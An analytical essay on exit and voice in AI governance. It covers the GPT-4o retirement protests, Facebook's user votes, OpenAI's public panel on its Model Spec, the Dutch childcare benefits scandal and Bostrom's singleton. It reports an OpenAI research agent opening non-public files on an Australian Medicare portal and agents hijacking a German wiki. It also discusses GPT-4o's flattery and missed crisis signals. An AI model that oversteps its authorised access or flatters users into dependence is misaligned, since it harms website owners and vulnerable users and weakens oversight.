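Many of these users attempted the exit that Lai thought GPT-4o's users could not imagine. They copied character descriptions, instructions and old conversations to other services, or tried to rebuild the companion on their own computers. Some felt that the same companion had returned. Others found that the new one had all the records and still "felt like someone different". So an attached user may have an exit, but can't tell whether it works until after the move. Switching services also replaces dependence on one company with dependence on another, and running a model at home takes equipment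 and skills that many people lack.

Users who chose voice first contacted the providers through customer service, feedback forms and email. One user seeking a refund found that the contact channel no longer existed. Users then organized boycotts, promoted hashtags and called for one-star ratings in app stores. They also appealed to consumer-protection and telecommunications authorities, the media and the courts. In these appeals, they had to describe the loss of a companion in legal terms, by claiming that the provider had infringed consumer rights, disposed of users' digital property or unilaterally cut a core service.

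The boycott set users against one another. Some Doubao users wanted to give Maoxiang bad ratings to put pressure on the company that owned both. Maoxiang's users objected that this would endanger their companions over a decision they had no part in. Others opposed reporting Maoxiang to the authorities, because the attention might lead to everybody losing access. Some users feared that other people's protest would harm them, much as other people's exit does in Hirschman's example of the school.

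It was harder to tell who was responsible than in OpenAI's case. A provider could say the rules had left it no choice, and users checked this claim by comparing the provider with its competitors. Some argued that if Maoxiang could continue, Doubao's closure must have been a business decision. Others replied that Maoxiang had different safeguards and was built for role-play. Competitors were useful even to users who did not want to switch, because their existence provided evidence against the provider's explanation.

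Complaints to a court or an agency might have been an effective form of voice. But Yuan and colleagues analysed what people wrote in public, so they cannot establish whether any channel worked, why providers acted as they did, or how common these experiences were. Their evidence on the aftermath is especially thin because 14 of the 34 posts they selected from that period disappeared before they could collect the discussions.

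### When the attachment may be the harm

There is a serious case for ignoring the protesters. In August 2025 OpenAI said that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", and that April it had rolled back an update that made the model too flattering. Earlier experiments found that people tend to trust flattering replies, so users may defend a model because of the same behaviour that harms them. If providers kept every model that users couldn't bear to lose, they would have a reason to encourage that attachment to all their models.

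Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, compared GPT-4o with two newer models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. They ran 14 scripted conversations about distress or companionship five times with each model, and a language model scored the 2,100 replies out of 10. Average empathy was 8.7 for GPT-4o and 8.8 for the other two, which was not a significant difference. The average score for noticing a crisis rose from 8.4 with GPT-4o to 9.2 with GPT-5-mini. In a conversation with a self-harming minor, GPT-4o scored 3.6 on this measure in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o scored higher on avoiding unsafe advice, at 9.7 against 9.3.

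The crisis scores are a good reason not to leave a vulnerable teenager with GPT-4o. The empathy scores are weaker evidence that users imagined their loss. They came from the researchers' own automated scoring platform, and all three models scored near the top of the scale, which left little room for differences. A ten-message script also can't reproduce a months-long relationship, and users may have missed a tone or a shared history that an empathy score doesn't measure.

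The argument that the protesters were unhealthily attached to GPT-4o also lets OpenAI dismiss criticism of its decision as a symptom. In November 2025 a member of its technical staff, who posts as roon, called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it "dies soon". Users could fairly wonder who at the company was weighing their interests. Many of them used the model for work, and calling them unhealthily attached does not address their complaint that losing it disrupted their routines.

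The users' defenders reply that the users wanted notice and a choice, which a provider can grant without endorsing the attachment. This is partly right. In Wu's figures, demands for control over which model they used and for a fair transition were common enough to take seriously, but more people asked OpenAI to keep the model. Keeping GPT-4o available indefinitely would also leave the safety problem unsolved.

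Advance notice is easier to defend, and concern about dependence strengthens the case for it. Willison reports the academic Casey Fiesler's point that people who already rely on a model for life advice may be hurt when it changes without warning, even if the change is for the better. Platformer argued that people should get several months to move between models, unless keeping the old one risks catastrophic harm.

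A provider can be held to account without doing what its users want, just as a court holds someone to account even when it rejects a complaint after hearing it. ChatGPT's users might have voted to retire GPT-4o, given how few still chose it. But the protesters had no body that could question the 0.1 per cent figure, hear evidence of harm from both keeping and withdrawing the model, and decide how long people needed to prepare.

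| Model withdrawn from ChatGPT | Announced | Withdrawn | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first time | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o, second time | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |

The last two rows come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The protest may have contributed to the longer periods, but OpenAI still chose them. Altman had promised "plenty of notice," but users got 15 days for the model they had fought hardest to keep, and his promise gave them no way to ask for more.

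## Votes and public panels run by providers

The users who wanted GPT-4o back had no procedure to follow, but a provider could create one by letting users vote on its rules or by asking a panel of ordinary people how its assistant should behave. Facebook held votes between 2009 and 2012, and AI companies have since tried panels.

*Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider, 2020) offers a way to judge such schemes by dividing Hirschman's voice into two kinds. (This is Seth Frey, not Bruno Frey, the economist who designed FOCJ.) Affective voice, such as debate, is expression that tries to move or persuade its audience, as most of the #keep4o posts did. Effective voice, such as a vote, "brings about a binding effect according to transparent processes". Frey and Schneider think people need both, and they warn that a community with too many voting mechanisms may neglect the slower work of reaching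 agreement.

Online services provide plenty of affective voice, some of which only looks effective. Frey and Schneider give the example of a social network's mute button, which changes only what one user sees. They also describe binding alternatives, such as a rule in Madrid that requires the city council to consider any proposal supported by 1 per cent of the population.

### Facebook's three votes

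In 2009 Facebook tried to change its terms of service. About 150,000 users joined a protest group and the company backed down, according to *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012) by EPIC, an American privacy group. That year Facebook also began to hold votes on its governing documents. A result would bind the company if at least 30 per cent of active users took part, and would otherwise be advisory.

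| Vote | Active users | Votes needed | Votes cast | Votes needed for each one cast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | 60 million | about 600,000 | 100 | About 75% for the new documents |
| June 2012 | 900 million | 270 million | 342,632 | 790 | 87% for the old documents |
| December 2012 | 1 billion | 300 million | 668,872 | 450 | 88% for the old documents |

The user numbers are rounded. For the June vote, Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* uses the 845 million monthly users in Facebook's share prospectus, which puts the required turnout at 253.5 million. Actual turnout fell far short of that figure too.

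The 2009 turnout was about 1 per cent of what the rule required. Facebook said it would treat the result as valid anyway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). It also said it would lower the threshold, as ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reported. But the threshold was still 30 per cent in 2012, and Facebook's growth had raised the number of votes needed from 60 million to 300 million.

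In June 2012 Facebook users rejected the company's proposals by 297,883 votes to about 45,000. The company called the turnout "a tiny fraction" of its user base, pointed out that the result was only advisory, and adopted the proposals the same day.

The December vote was on proposals that would end user voting and let Facebook combine its data about people with Instagram's. Users had to accept or reject all the changes together. ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012) reports 589,141 votes for keeping the existing documents and 79,731 for the changes. Facebook ended the votes anyway. It had complained that the system "incentivized the quantity of comments over their quality", according to AFP's *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012), and the German broadcaster DW adds that low turnout had already led Facebook to look for alternatives.

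Facebook was following its published rule in 2012, but it waived the threshold the one time voters sided with the company and relied on it the two times they did not.

There is a decent argument for some turnout threshold, because 0.06 per cent of users voted against the December changes and nobody knows what the rest wanted. Frey and Schneider list possible reasons for the low turnout in 2009, including laziness, ignorance of the vote, dull legal documents and dislike of both options. But a 30 per cent threshold had no realistic chance of being met. Even a threshold of 1 per cent, as in Madrid, would have required 2 million votes in 2009 and 10 million in December 2012, and turnout in all three polls would have fallen short.

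The rule also gave Facebook's supporters a reason not to vote. Suppose 290 million people had voted against the December changes and 9 million for them. The total of 299 million would have been too low to bind the company. Another 2 million votes from supporters would have raised the total above 300 million and made their own side's defeat binding. Anyone who abstained was in effect helping the company, whatever they thought of its plans.

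Facebook's user votes achieved less than the earlier protest. In 2009, 150,000 people with no formal power got Facebook to withdraw its terms. In 2012, almost four times as many people voted in an official ballot, but it changed nothing. One likely reason is that low turnout gave Facebook a respectable answer to its critics. Researchers quoted by ITPro had predicted this in 2009, calling the exercise "democracy theatre" and arguing that Facebook was using the appearance of user involvement "to ward off future criticism". Their description fits the 2012 results well, though it may be unfair to the people who designed the votes.

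### OpenAI asks a thousand people

A vote open to a billion people is weak evidence of what most of them want, because the voters select themselves. A random sample of 1,000 would be better evidence. If everyone sampled answered, the result would usually be within about 3 percentage points of the true figure for all billion. Each person would also have more reason to think about the question, because theirs would be one of only 1,000 answers.

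In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran Collective Constitutional AI, an exercise that turned statements and votes from the public into written principles for training a model. Two years later OpenAI asked the public about rules it had already written in its Model Spec, a public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The Model Spec gives each rule a level of authority. Users can override a "guideline", such as the one against swearing, even indirectly by asking the model to talk like a pirate, but they cannot override a "root" rule, such as the ban on helping to make biological weapons.

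For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on contentious subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI picked the prompts and generated the answers. Participants did not have to read the Model Spec.

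OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

If OpenAI calculated the 80 per cent figure by comparing answers two at a time, a common way to compare rankings, random guessing would score 50 per cent. A high score can also hide an important disagreement. Suppose a participant ranks four answers A, B, C, D and the model ranks them B, A, C, D. They agree on five of the six pairs, or 83 per cent, but disagree about which answer the assistant should give.

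OpenAI also points out that the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from people's support for the rules.

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposals. In one, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked them against the reasons people had given. The researcher noticed some things the automatic method missed, such as how important participants thought it was to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals, so they could not say whether it had understood them.

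### What OpenAI changed and what it refused

OpenAI staff weighed the proposals against safety policy and product plans. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

One adopted change reworded the rule on political persuasion. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the results, the old version allowed "general persuasive political content". The new one allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and adds that the topic, party or politician makes no difference. This looks more like a clarification than a new policy.

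The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains the new wording, which allows an assistant to write a speech for a candidate but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The same edition includes an example answer condemning conversion therapy, with a note that pseudoscientific practices "can be critiqued". That may also have come from the survey, since it was one of the subjects on which people had disagreed with the rules.

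OpenAI turned down two popular requests, according to OwnYourAI. Many participants wanted the assistant to write political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI refused because of the danger of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also wanted erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had no objection in principle but said it needed more research and better safeguards. It already knew about this demand, because users and developers had been asking for a "grown-up mode" since it published the first Model Spec in May 2024. In the October edition, OpenAI still ruled out most erotica but said it was exploring how to allow it.

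The refusal on political targeting is easy to defend, because a participant who saw one persuasive letter could not judge the effect of a campaign sending ten million, each written for its reader. OpenAI likewise says that the study measured reactions to individual prompts and left out wider social effects. But OpenAI designed the study, and it could have told participants about those effects, let them hear from experts and asked them again. Its objection supports giving a panel more time and information more than it supports the company deciding alone.

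OpenAI also said that public input was less likely to change a rule the higher its authority. This is understandable for rules about weapons, but it also means that the public has the most influence over defaults that users can already change for themselves and the least over rules they cannot override. Those rules include the ban on targeted political persuasion, which is a root rule, and the ban on erotica, which is a "system" rule.

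OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes how the company now revises the document. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final text. Outsiders can send feedback. According to the post, OpenAI is investing in collective alignment, but the post announces no second round and gives the public no role in approving changes.

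| | Facebook's votes | OpenAI's panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Any active user | About 1,000 recruits who could read English |
| Who set the agenda | Facebook wrote the proposals | OpenAI chose the prompts and the answers |
| Did the result bind the company? | Only if 30% of users voted | No |
| Could the company end it? | Yes, and it did | Yes, since it never promised to repeat it |

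Facebook's users had a vote that could bind the company under a published rule, and OpenAI's participants did not. But OpenAI's panel probably had more effect in practice, because it led to at least some new wording that the company might not otherwise have written. Neither group could remove the people in charge, as members of the jurisdictions Bruno Frey proposed could.

### The people a panel can reach

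The best argument for panels is that they include people who would never boycott or protest. Ten accounts wrote more than a quarter of the #keep4o posts in Lai's sample. On a panel, someone who has never posted about an AI model counts as much as any of those ten would. A free user counts as much as a subscriber, and people without an account can also take part.

Panels also produce reasons, which cancelled accounts do not. Each of OpenAI's participants explained why one answer was better than another. OpenAI published the data, so outsiders can compare what participants wanted with what the company did. It also gave reasons for its refusals. In Kun's terms, this provides some of the information and discussion that accountability needs, but not the sanction.

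How well a panel represents people depends on how the organizers choose it. OpenAI required participants to read English, which excluded most of the world. This matters more than the small sample size that OpenAI lists as a limitation, because a random sample of 1,000 is about as accurate for a billion people as for a million. But if a third of the participants lived in the United States, the other 18 countries had only about 37 each on average. Even a random sample of that size could be off by 16 percentage points, so the study provides almost no evidence of what Kenyans or Chileans in particular want from an assistant.

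### Whether the company should be deciding at all

Some critics think that even a better panel would leave the wrong people making the decision. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that control of AI belongs to democratic politics. He borrows the word "subpolitics" from the sociologist Ulrich Beck for politics within one part of society, such as a profession or a standards body. Data scientists and policy specialists argue there about what is fair, using their own methods and standards of evidence, and people without the right qualifications cannot take part. He counts the academic conference where he presented the paper as an example. He favours public participation but warns that companies can co-opt it.

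His case depends on AI being political, in two senses he takes from the philosopher Langdon Winner. First, an AI system can settle a political dispute without anybody voting on it. An error-prone system for detecting benefit fraud, with decisions that are hard to appeal, cuts welfare spending much as a new law would. Second, AI can favour a particular kind of society. Training large language models takes so much computing power that it suits a market with a few huge companies. If he is right, the important decisions include whether to use AI at all in a field such as child protection. OpenAI's participants could say which of four answers they preferred, but nobody asked them where the company should sell its models.

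Bogiatzis-Gibbons distinguishes a weak form of democratic control from a strong one. The weak form covers only governments' own use of AI. Governments would have to make that use public, follow laws passed by an elected legislature and answer to a supervisor independent of the executive. The strong form covers all AI, including what companies do with it, and would use institutions such as citizens' assemblies. Unlike a company's panel, an assembly can have a legal mandate.

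He answers the worry that the public would stifle innovation by arguing that democratic control does not mean a vote on every technical choice. He responds to the concern that ordinary people know too little by saying that assemblies can call experts, provided the experts disagree with one another, because otherwise they end up running the assembly. He also rejects the view that a company may do as it likes with its own property, partly because AI systems often draw on public subsidies and other people's open-source code.

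Governments can abuse control over AI too. Bogiatzis-Gibbons wants independent supervision because governments tend to spy on their citizens outside the law. Giving ministers control over an assistant's political content is especially risky, because they would write the rules for how it describes them to millions of people. Many people might reasonably trust a company's panel more than a government department on that subject.

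States also leave people out. Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that they are very unlikely to give votes to non-citizens, but relies on them because they can enforce laws. An American citizens' assembly could have real power over OpenAI, but it would have no seats for the Kenyans and Chileans who took part in OpenAI's survey, which the company could ignore.

OpenAI's own rules rely partly on exit. The Model Spec gives wide freedom to developers who build products on its models, on the theory that those who restrict their users too much will be "less competitive in an open market". As a check on OpenAI's own conduct towards the public, it provides for publication and a chance to comment. A law could go further without dictating what an assistant may say. It could require a large provider to convene a randomly chosen panel every year, let the panel set part of its own agenda, and either adopt its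 recommendations or defend a refusal before an independent body. The company could not abolish the panel when it disliked the answers, as Facebook abolished its votes. A legislature might also let foreigners sit on such a panel, even if it would never let them vote in its elections.

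## People subject to an AI system they did not choose

A benefits office may use an AI system to decide whose claim to investigate, and an AI agent may break into a stranger's website. The claimant and the website's owner have no subscription to cancel, so they depend on voice. A panel can include people who have never opened an account with the provider, but usually nobody consults them. In the Netherlands, thousands of parents needed years to get their complaints acted on.

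### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays working parents a childcare benefit in advance and recovers any overpayment later. In 2013 the benefits office of the Tax Administration began using a risk model to choose which claims its staff should check. The model learned patterns from past claims that staff had marked as correct or incorrect, then scored new claims, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the system gave staff no reason for a high score.

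The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Foreign parents who live legally in the Netherlands can claim the benefit too, so being foreign was no evidence of a wrong claim. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the Tax Administration €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. Dutch journalists reported in 2021 that a low income also raised the score.

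A separate anti-fraud team also investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped their clients' benefits, so the number of victims does not show how many people the model flagged.

Most of the damage came after the check. Suppose a mother received €12,000 towards childcare that cost €14,000, but had proof of paying only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. Officials and judges read the law as all or nothing, so she had to repay the full €12,000. If they had reduced her benefit in proportion to the costs she could prove, she would have owed about €430. If officials decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, they also refused her a payment plan she could afford.

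Early official estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. By 2025 nearly 70,000 people had applied for redress, and the government had recognized more than 40,000 of them as victims. Many had lost their savings, and some had lost their homes.

### Why it took more than six years

In 2014 the benefits office stopped paying about 300 families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, took up their cases. In 2017 the National Ombudsman concluded that the office had treated the families unfairly and should compensate them. A lawyer inside the office, Sandra Palmen, had given her superiors similar advice that spring. They set it aside, and parliament did not see her memo until 2020.

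Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws then uncovered more of the story, and the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept demanding documents from ministers. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice". The government promised each victim at least €30,000 and resigned on 15 January 2021.

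The parents had always been able to object formally to a decision and appeal to a court, and some did. But until 2019 the court upheld the benefits office's demands, although it had the power to overrule them.

The parents also had trouble finding one another. Each received a letter about her own claim and could easily believe the mistake was hers. Some who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost completely blacked out. González Pérez could see a pattern because she had many clients from the same agency.

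Voters and politicians also contributed to the problem. In 2013, after news that Bulgarian gangs had defrauded the Dutch benefits system, parliament demanded tougher action against fraud. The people harmed by this were a small minority, and those without Dutch citizenship couldn't vote in national elections. An equal vote gives a minority little power unless other voters or a court take up its case.

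The final sanction was mild. An election was due two months after the resignation anyway, and Mark Rutte, the outgoing prime minister, led the next government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the Tax Administration. Thousands of parents were still waiting for a full settlement in 2025. Even so, voice led to a change in the law and money for the parents, neither of which they could have gotten by leaving.

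### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

The second case did far less harm. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Researchers use the portal for aggregate figures, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, and the government called the impact "relatively minor".

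The Australian public heard nothing about the Medicare breach for three months. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
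| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency notices the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| Late September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |
| 6 October | A parliamentary committee questions OpenAI |

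OpenAI therefore knew for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia, and then wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. On 18 September the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI to put nothing in the public domain "without mutual agreement". The government released the messages in November because a senator, Fatima Payman, had requested them.

The committee had 12 members, from the governing Labor party, the opposition Liberals and independents. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to appear before it and began with an apology. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that staff had treated the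 breach as a technical matter and so had not thought of contacting ministers.

The committee also obtained promises from OpenAI to report breaches at once, even with partial information, and to monitor models in real time during training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that the company was reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025. OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours the week before, which was some early evidence of change.

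Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. People cannot complain about an intrusion they have not heard of, so Australians' voice depended on disclosure by the company they might want to complain about. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support a law requiring companies to report such incidents.

The European Union already has such a law. Its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most serious within two days, according to Fortune (2026). In September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about a German wiki that the company's agents had hijacked, but it would not say when the report arrived. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Under a 15-day limit starting on 12 August, the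 Australian report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. But a minor breach might not count as serious under such a rule.

The Australian committee had limited power over OpenAI because the company is based in San Francisco. Sam Altman declined to appear, and the committee could not easily compel someone who lives abroad. But OpenAI had reasons to cooperate, since it wanted Australia to change its copyright law and the government was already considering new rules for AI companies. A forum without direct power over a company can still matter if it belongs to a state that may legislate.

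On 10 November the government announced a plan for a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that failed to report incidents quickly or refused independent checks of their models. The government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). One recommendation was to consider a new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a company's AI model.

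OpenAI will probably face no penalty for the June breach itself. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a news report, says that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. In Kun's terms, Australians have so far obtained information and discussion, but no sanction beyond bad publicity.

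### Questions to ask about a system in use

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) apply Hirschman's concepts of exit and voice to AI systems already in use. They argue that whoever runs a system should ask what power the people it affects have if it fails. On exit, the operator should ask whether those people can withdraw completely, whether withdrawing is risky, whether they have an alternative, and what happens to their data afterwards. On voice, the operator should ask whether they can turn a concern into a matter of public interest, whether they have clear channels for proposals, whether anyone considers and tests those proposals, and whether they receive regular updates.

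The table puts most of these questions to the two cases.

| Question | Dutch parents | Australians |
|---|---|---|
| Can they withdraw completely? | They could stop claiming, but would keep their debts | No, because they had never taken part |
| Is withdrawing risky? | Yes, since some could not afford to work without the benefit | They had nothing to withdraw from |
| Do they have an alternative? | No other body paid the benefit | No other provider's service would have kept the agent out |
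| Can they make it a public issue? | Yes, after years of help from lawyers, journalists and members of parliament | Yes, once the government announced the breach |
| Do they have a clear channel? | Yes, but the courts sided with the benefits office until 2019 | They could go to their own parliament, but had no channel to OpenAI |
| Do they receive updates? | They received letters without reasons and blacked-out files | They heard nothing for three months |

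The Dutch case also does poorly on the question about data. In 2018 the Tax Administration still held records of 1.4 million Dutch citizens' second nationality, years after it should have deleted them.

Dobbe and colleagues want people to have both exit and voice, so that anyone can leave but enough people stay because they believe they can raise concerns. They also say that administrators must treat people as both consumers and citizens with a right to dissent. They are also concerned about groups that are harmed by the design but that the designers never thought of as users. This describes the Australians well, since OpenAI's agent was working for OpenAI.

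Some of their examples are less convincing. They suggest preserving exit by letting vulnerable groups opt out of a public body's facial recognition system. That would help people who don't want to be scanned, but a similar right to opt out of fraud checks wouldn't work, because fraudsters would use it. Their example of voice is an agreement that contractors must pass on to anyone whose data the system will use, but this tells people what will happen to them without giving them a way to change it.

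Another difficulty is that the questions are mainly for the people who develop and run the system. The benefits office received the right answer from its own lawyer in 2017 and ignored it. Dobbe and colleagues recognize that high-stakes systems need democratic oversight with "teeth", but their questions cannot provide it.

### Why a personal explanation is not enough

Would giving each Dutch parent a proper explanation have helped? In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that explanations to individuals cannot replace public scrutiny of a government's AI systems. Pamuk starts with counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have to change for her to get a different decision. For example, an immigration office might tell an applicant that she needs more money in the bank.

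Such advice can help her get the permit, but she has to take it on trust. She needs the permit, so she has little choice but to follow the advice, and this gives the state power over how she lives. The explanation also presents her circumstances as the problem and leaves out the office's own standards.

The Dutch model would have exposed another weakness of counterfactual explanations. Pamuk notes that a useful counterfactual concerns something the person can change, which excludes race and gender. A letter written this way might have told the mother to keep every receipt, but it would have left out that a Dutch citizen with the same receipts would have had a lower score. That fact was the one most likely to make her problem a public issue.

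Pamuk also criticizes technical transparency, such as publishing a model's structure and the weight of each factor. Most people can't use this information without help from experts, who often work for the company that built the system. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, was unusually open about a tool that scores the risk that a child will suffer abuse or neglect. It published much of its data and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool discriminates, and Pamuk argues that officials never publicly defended their choices to the families most affected.

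Pamuk proposes a "system-level justification" instead. Officials would have to explain in public what they designed the system to achieve, how well it works, and who gains and loses from it. Legislators, journalists and citizens could then question them and press for changes or resignations. In the Dutch case, officials would have had to say how many correct claims the model flagged and how they weighed a ruined family against an undetected fraud.

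Pamuk's best example is the algorithm that set British school-leavers' A-level grades in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled their exams. Almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with past years. The algorithm was legal, but students protested, ministers abandoned the grades within days, and two senior officials lost their posts.

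According to Pamuk, the government's explanations let the public trace the unfair results to particular choices. Timing probably mattered at least as much. The students all got their grades on the same morning and could compare them immediately, like the people in Medina's story who all face the same rise in the price of water, while the Dutch letters arrived separately over several years.

A justification also needs an audience that cares. If Dutch officials had defended the model in 2013 as a way to catch fraudsters, many voters might have approved. Pamuk accepts that political scrutiny may fail and sees it as an addition to the courts, which have to protect people whom the majority is willing to sacrifice. The Dutch court also failed for years, but information about the whole system, such as the role of nationality, would have given the parents' lawyers a much stronger case than any single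 file could.

The Medicare case shows the same difference between explaining an incident and justifying a system. OpenAI emailed Services Australia to explain what the agent had done. The hearing revealed how the company had handled it, and that it had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of similar incidents. Kwon's reported answers focused on faster warnings and better monitoring. A justification in Pamuk's sense would also have to cover why a company should be allowed to let models with reduced safeguards act on other people's websites, and who should bear the risk.

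Pamuk's theory is about officials, who owe citizens an account because they act in the citizens' name. OpenAI does not act in Australians' name, so Australians need a law to impose a similar duty on it. They would also benefit from a fuller account from their own government, which has published the review's recommendations but not the full report, apparently for national security reasons.

### Moving abroad or changing supplier

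Emigration, which defenders of exit could suggest, would have required the Dutch mother to give up her job and her home, and she would still have owed €12,000 in the Netherlands. A refugee with a Dutch residence permit might have had no right to settle anywhere else. Even a parent who managed to move could find that the next country's benefits office also used a risk model.

Emigration is even less useful against an agent that can reach public websites anywhere. An Australian who objected to OpenAI's conduct could move to Germany and find that its agents had reached websites there too. As with Hirschman's public harms, people can leave a place or a provider and still be affected by it.

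Governments can change supplier on their citizens' behalf, but this would have done little in either case. The Dutch Tax Administration was itself the provider, since it ran the model and decided what to do with the scores. Different software would not have changed the repayment rules. The Australian breach did not depend on a government contract, so cancelling one would not have kept the agent out.

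A government can still punish a supplier by cancelling its contract, and the Pentagon's break with Anthropic showed how much pressure a large customer can apply. But the people who use a public service don't have this power. Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs has tested a search tool on its website that uses an OpenAI model, according to iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs trials AI-enabled search*. Veterans can ignore the tool and phone the call centre, but they can't choose a different model for it. Suppliers don't always face competition for such work, either. Startup Daily reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had won its second Australian government contract as the only company invited to bid.

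Governments face obstacles to changing AI supplier besides the price of new software. Pamuk points out that officials often do not understand the AI systems they use and rely on the developers to explain them. Their agency may struggle to judge whether a rival's system would be better. Australia also has reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI and Anthropic, because its security agencies want them to train models in the country and hope this will give the government "access and influence" over the most advanced systems. The government's threat to leave becomes less credible the more it wants that access.

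## Exit under a single dominant AI system

A government that dislikes one AI supplier's terms can still turn to another, even if it would prefer the first one's system. It would lose that option if one system became so dominant that nothing could replace it. The extreme case is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and can control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

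A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or an AI powerful enough that nobody could oppose it. Bostrom also includes a moral code that nearly everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. An AI singleton might do so little beyond keeping the peace that people would hardly notice it.

Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not arise eventually, and that it could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could end arms races and stop a small group from using a new technology against everybody else. A bad one would have no outside competition to limit the damage. A badly run state today may fall behind its neighbours, lose people to emigration, or face a revolution by citizens who have seen that life is better elsewhere. None of this would help people in a bad singleton. They would also have nothing to compare it with, whereas the Chinese users who lost their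 AI companions could at least check Doubao's excuse against what Maoxiang did.

### Popularity, capability and control

People call an AI provider "dominant" when it has the most users, when its system is far better than the others, or when it can stop others from competing. These conditions have very different consequences for exit.

| Condition | What a person gives up by leaving |
|---|---|
| One company has most of the users | Perhaps very little, if a rival's system is as good |
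| One system is far more capable than its rivals | Whatever only that system can do |
| One agency can stop rivals from arising | Everything such systems offer, because there is no other provider |

In early 2026 ChatGPT had far more users than Claude, but their models were about equally capable. In June, Epoch AI, a research institute that combines more than 50 tests into one capability score, gave OpenAI's best model 161.3 and Anthropic's 161.0. Conversely, a company could have a system years ahead of any other but very few users if it kept the system for its own research.

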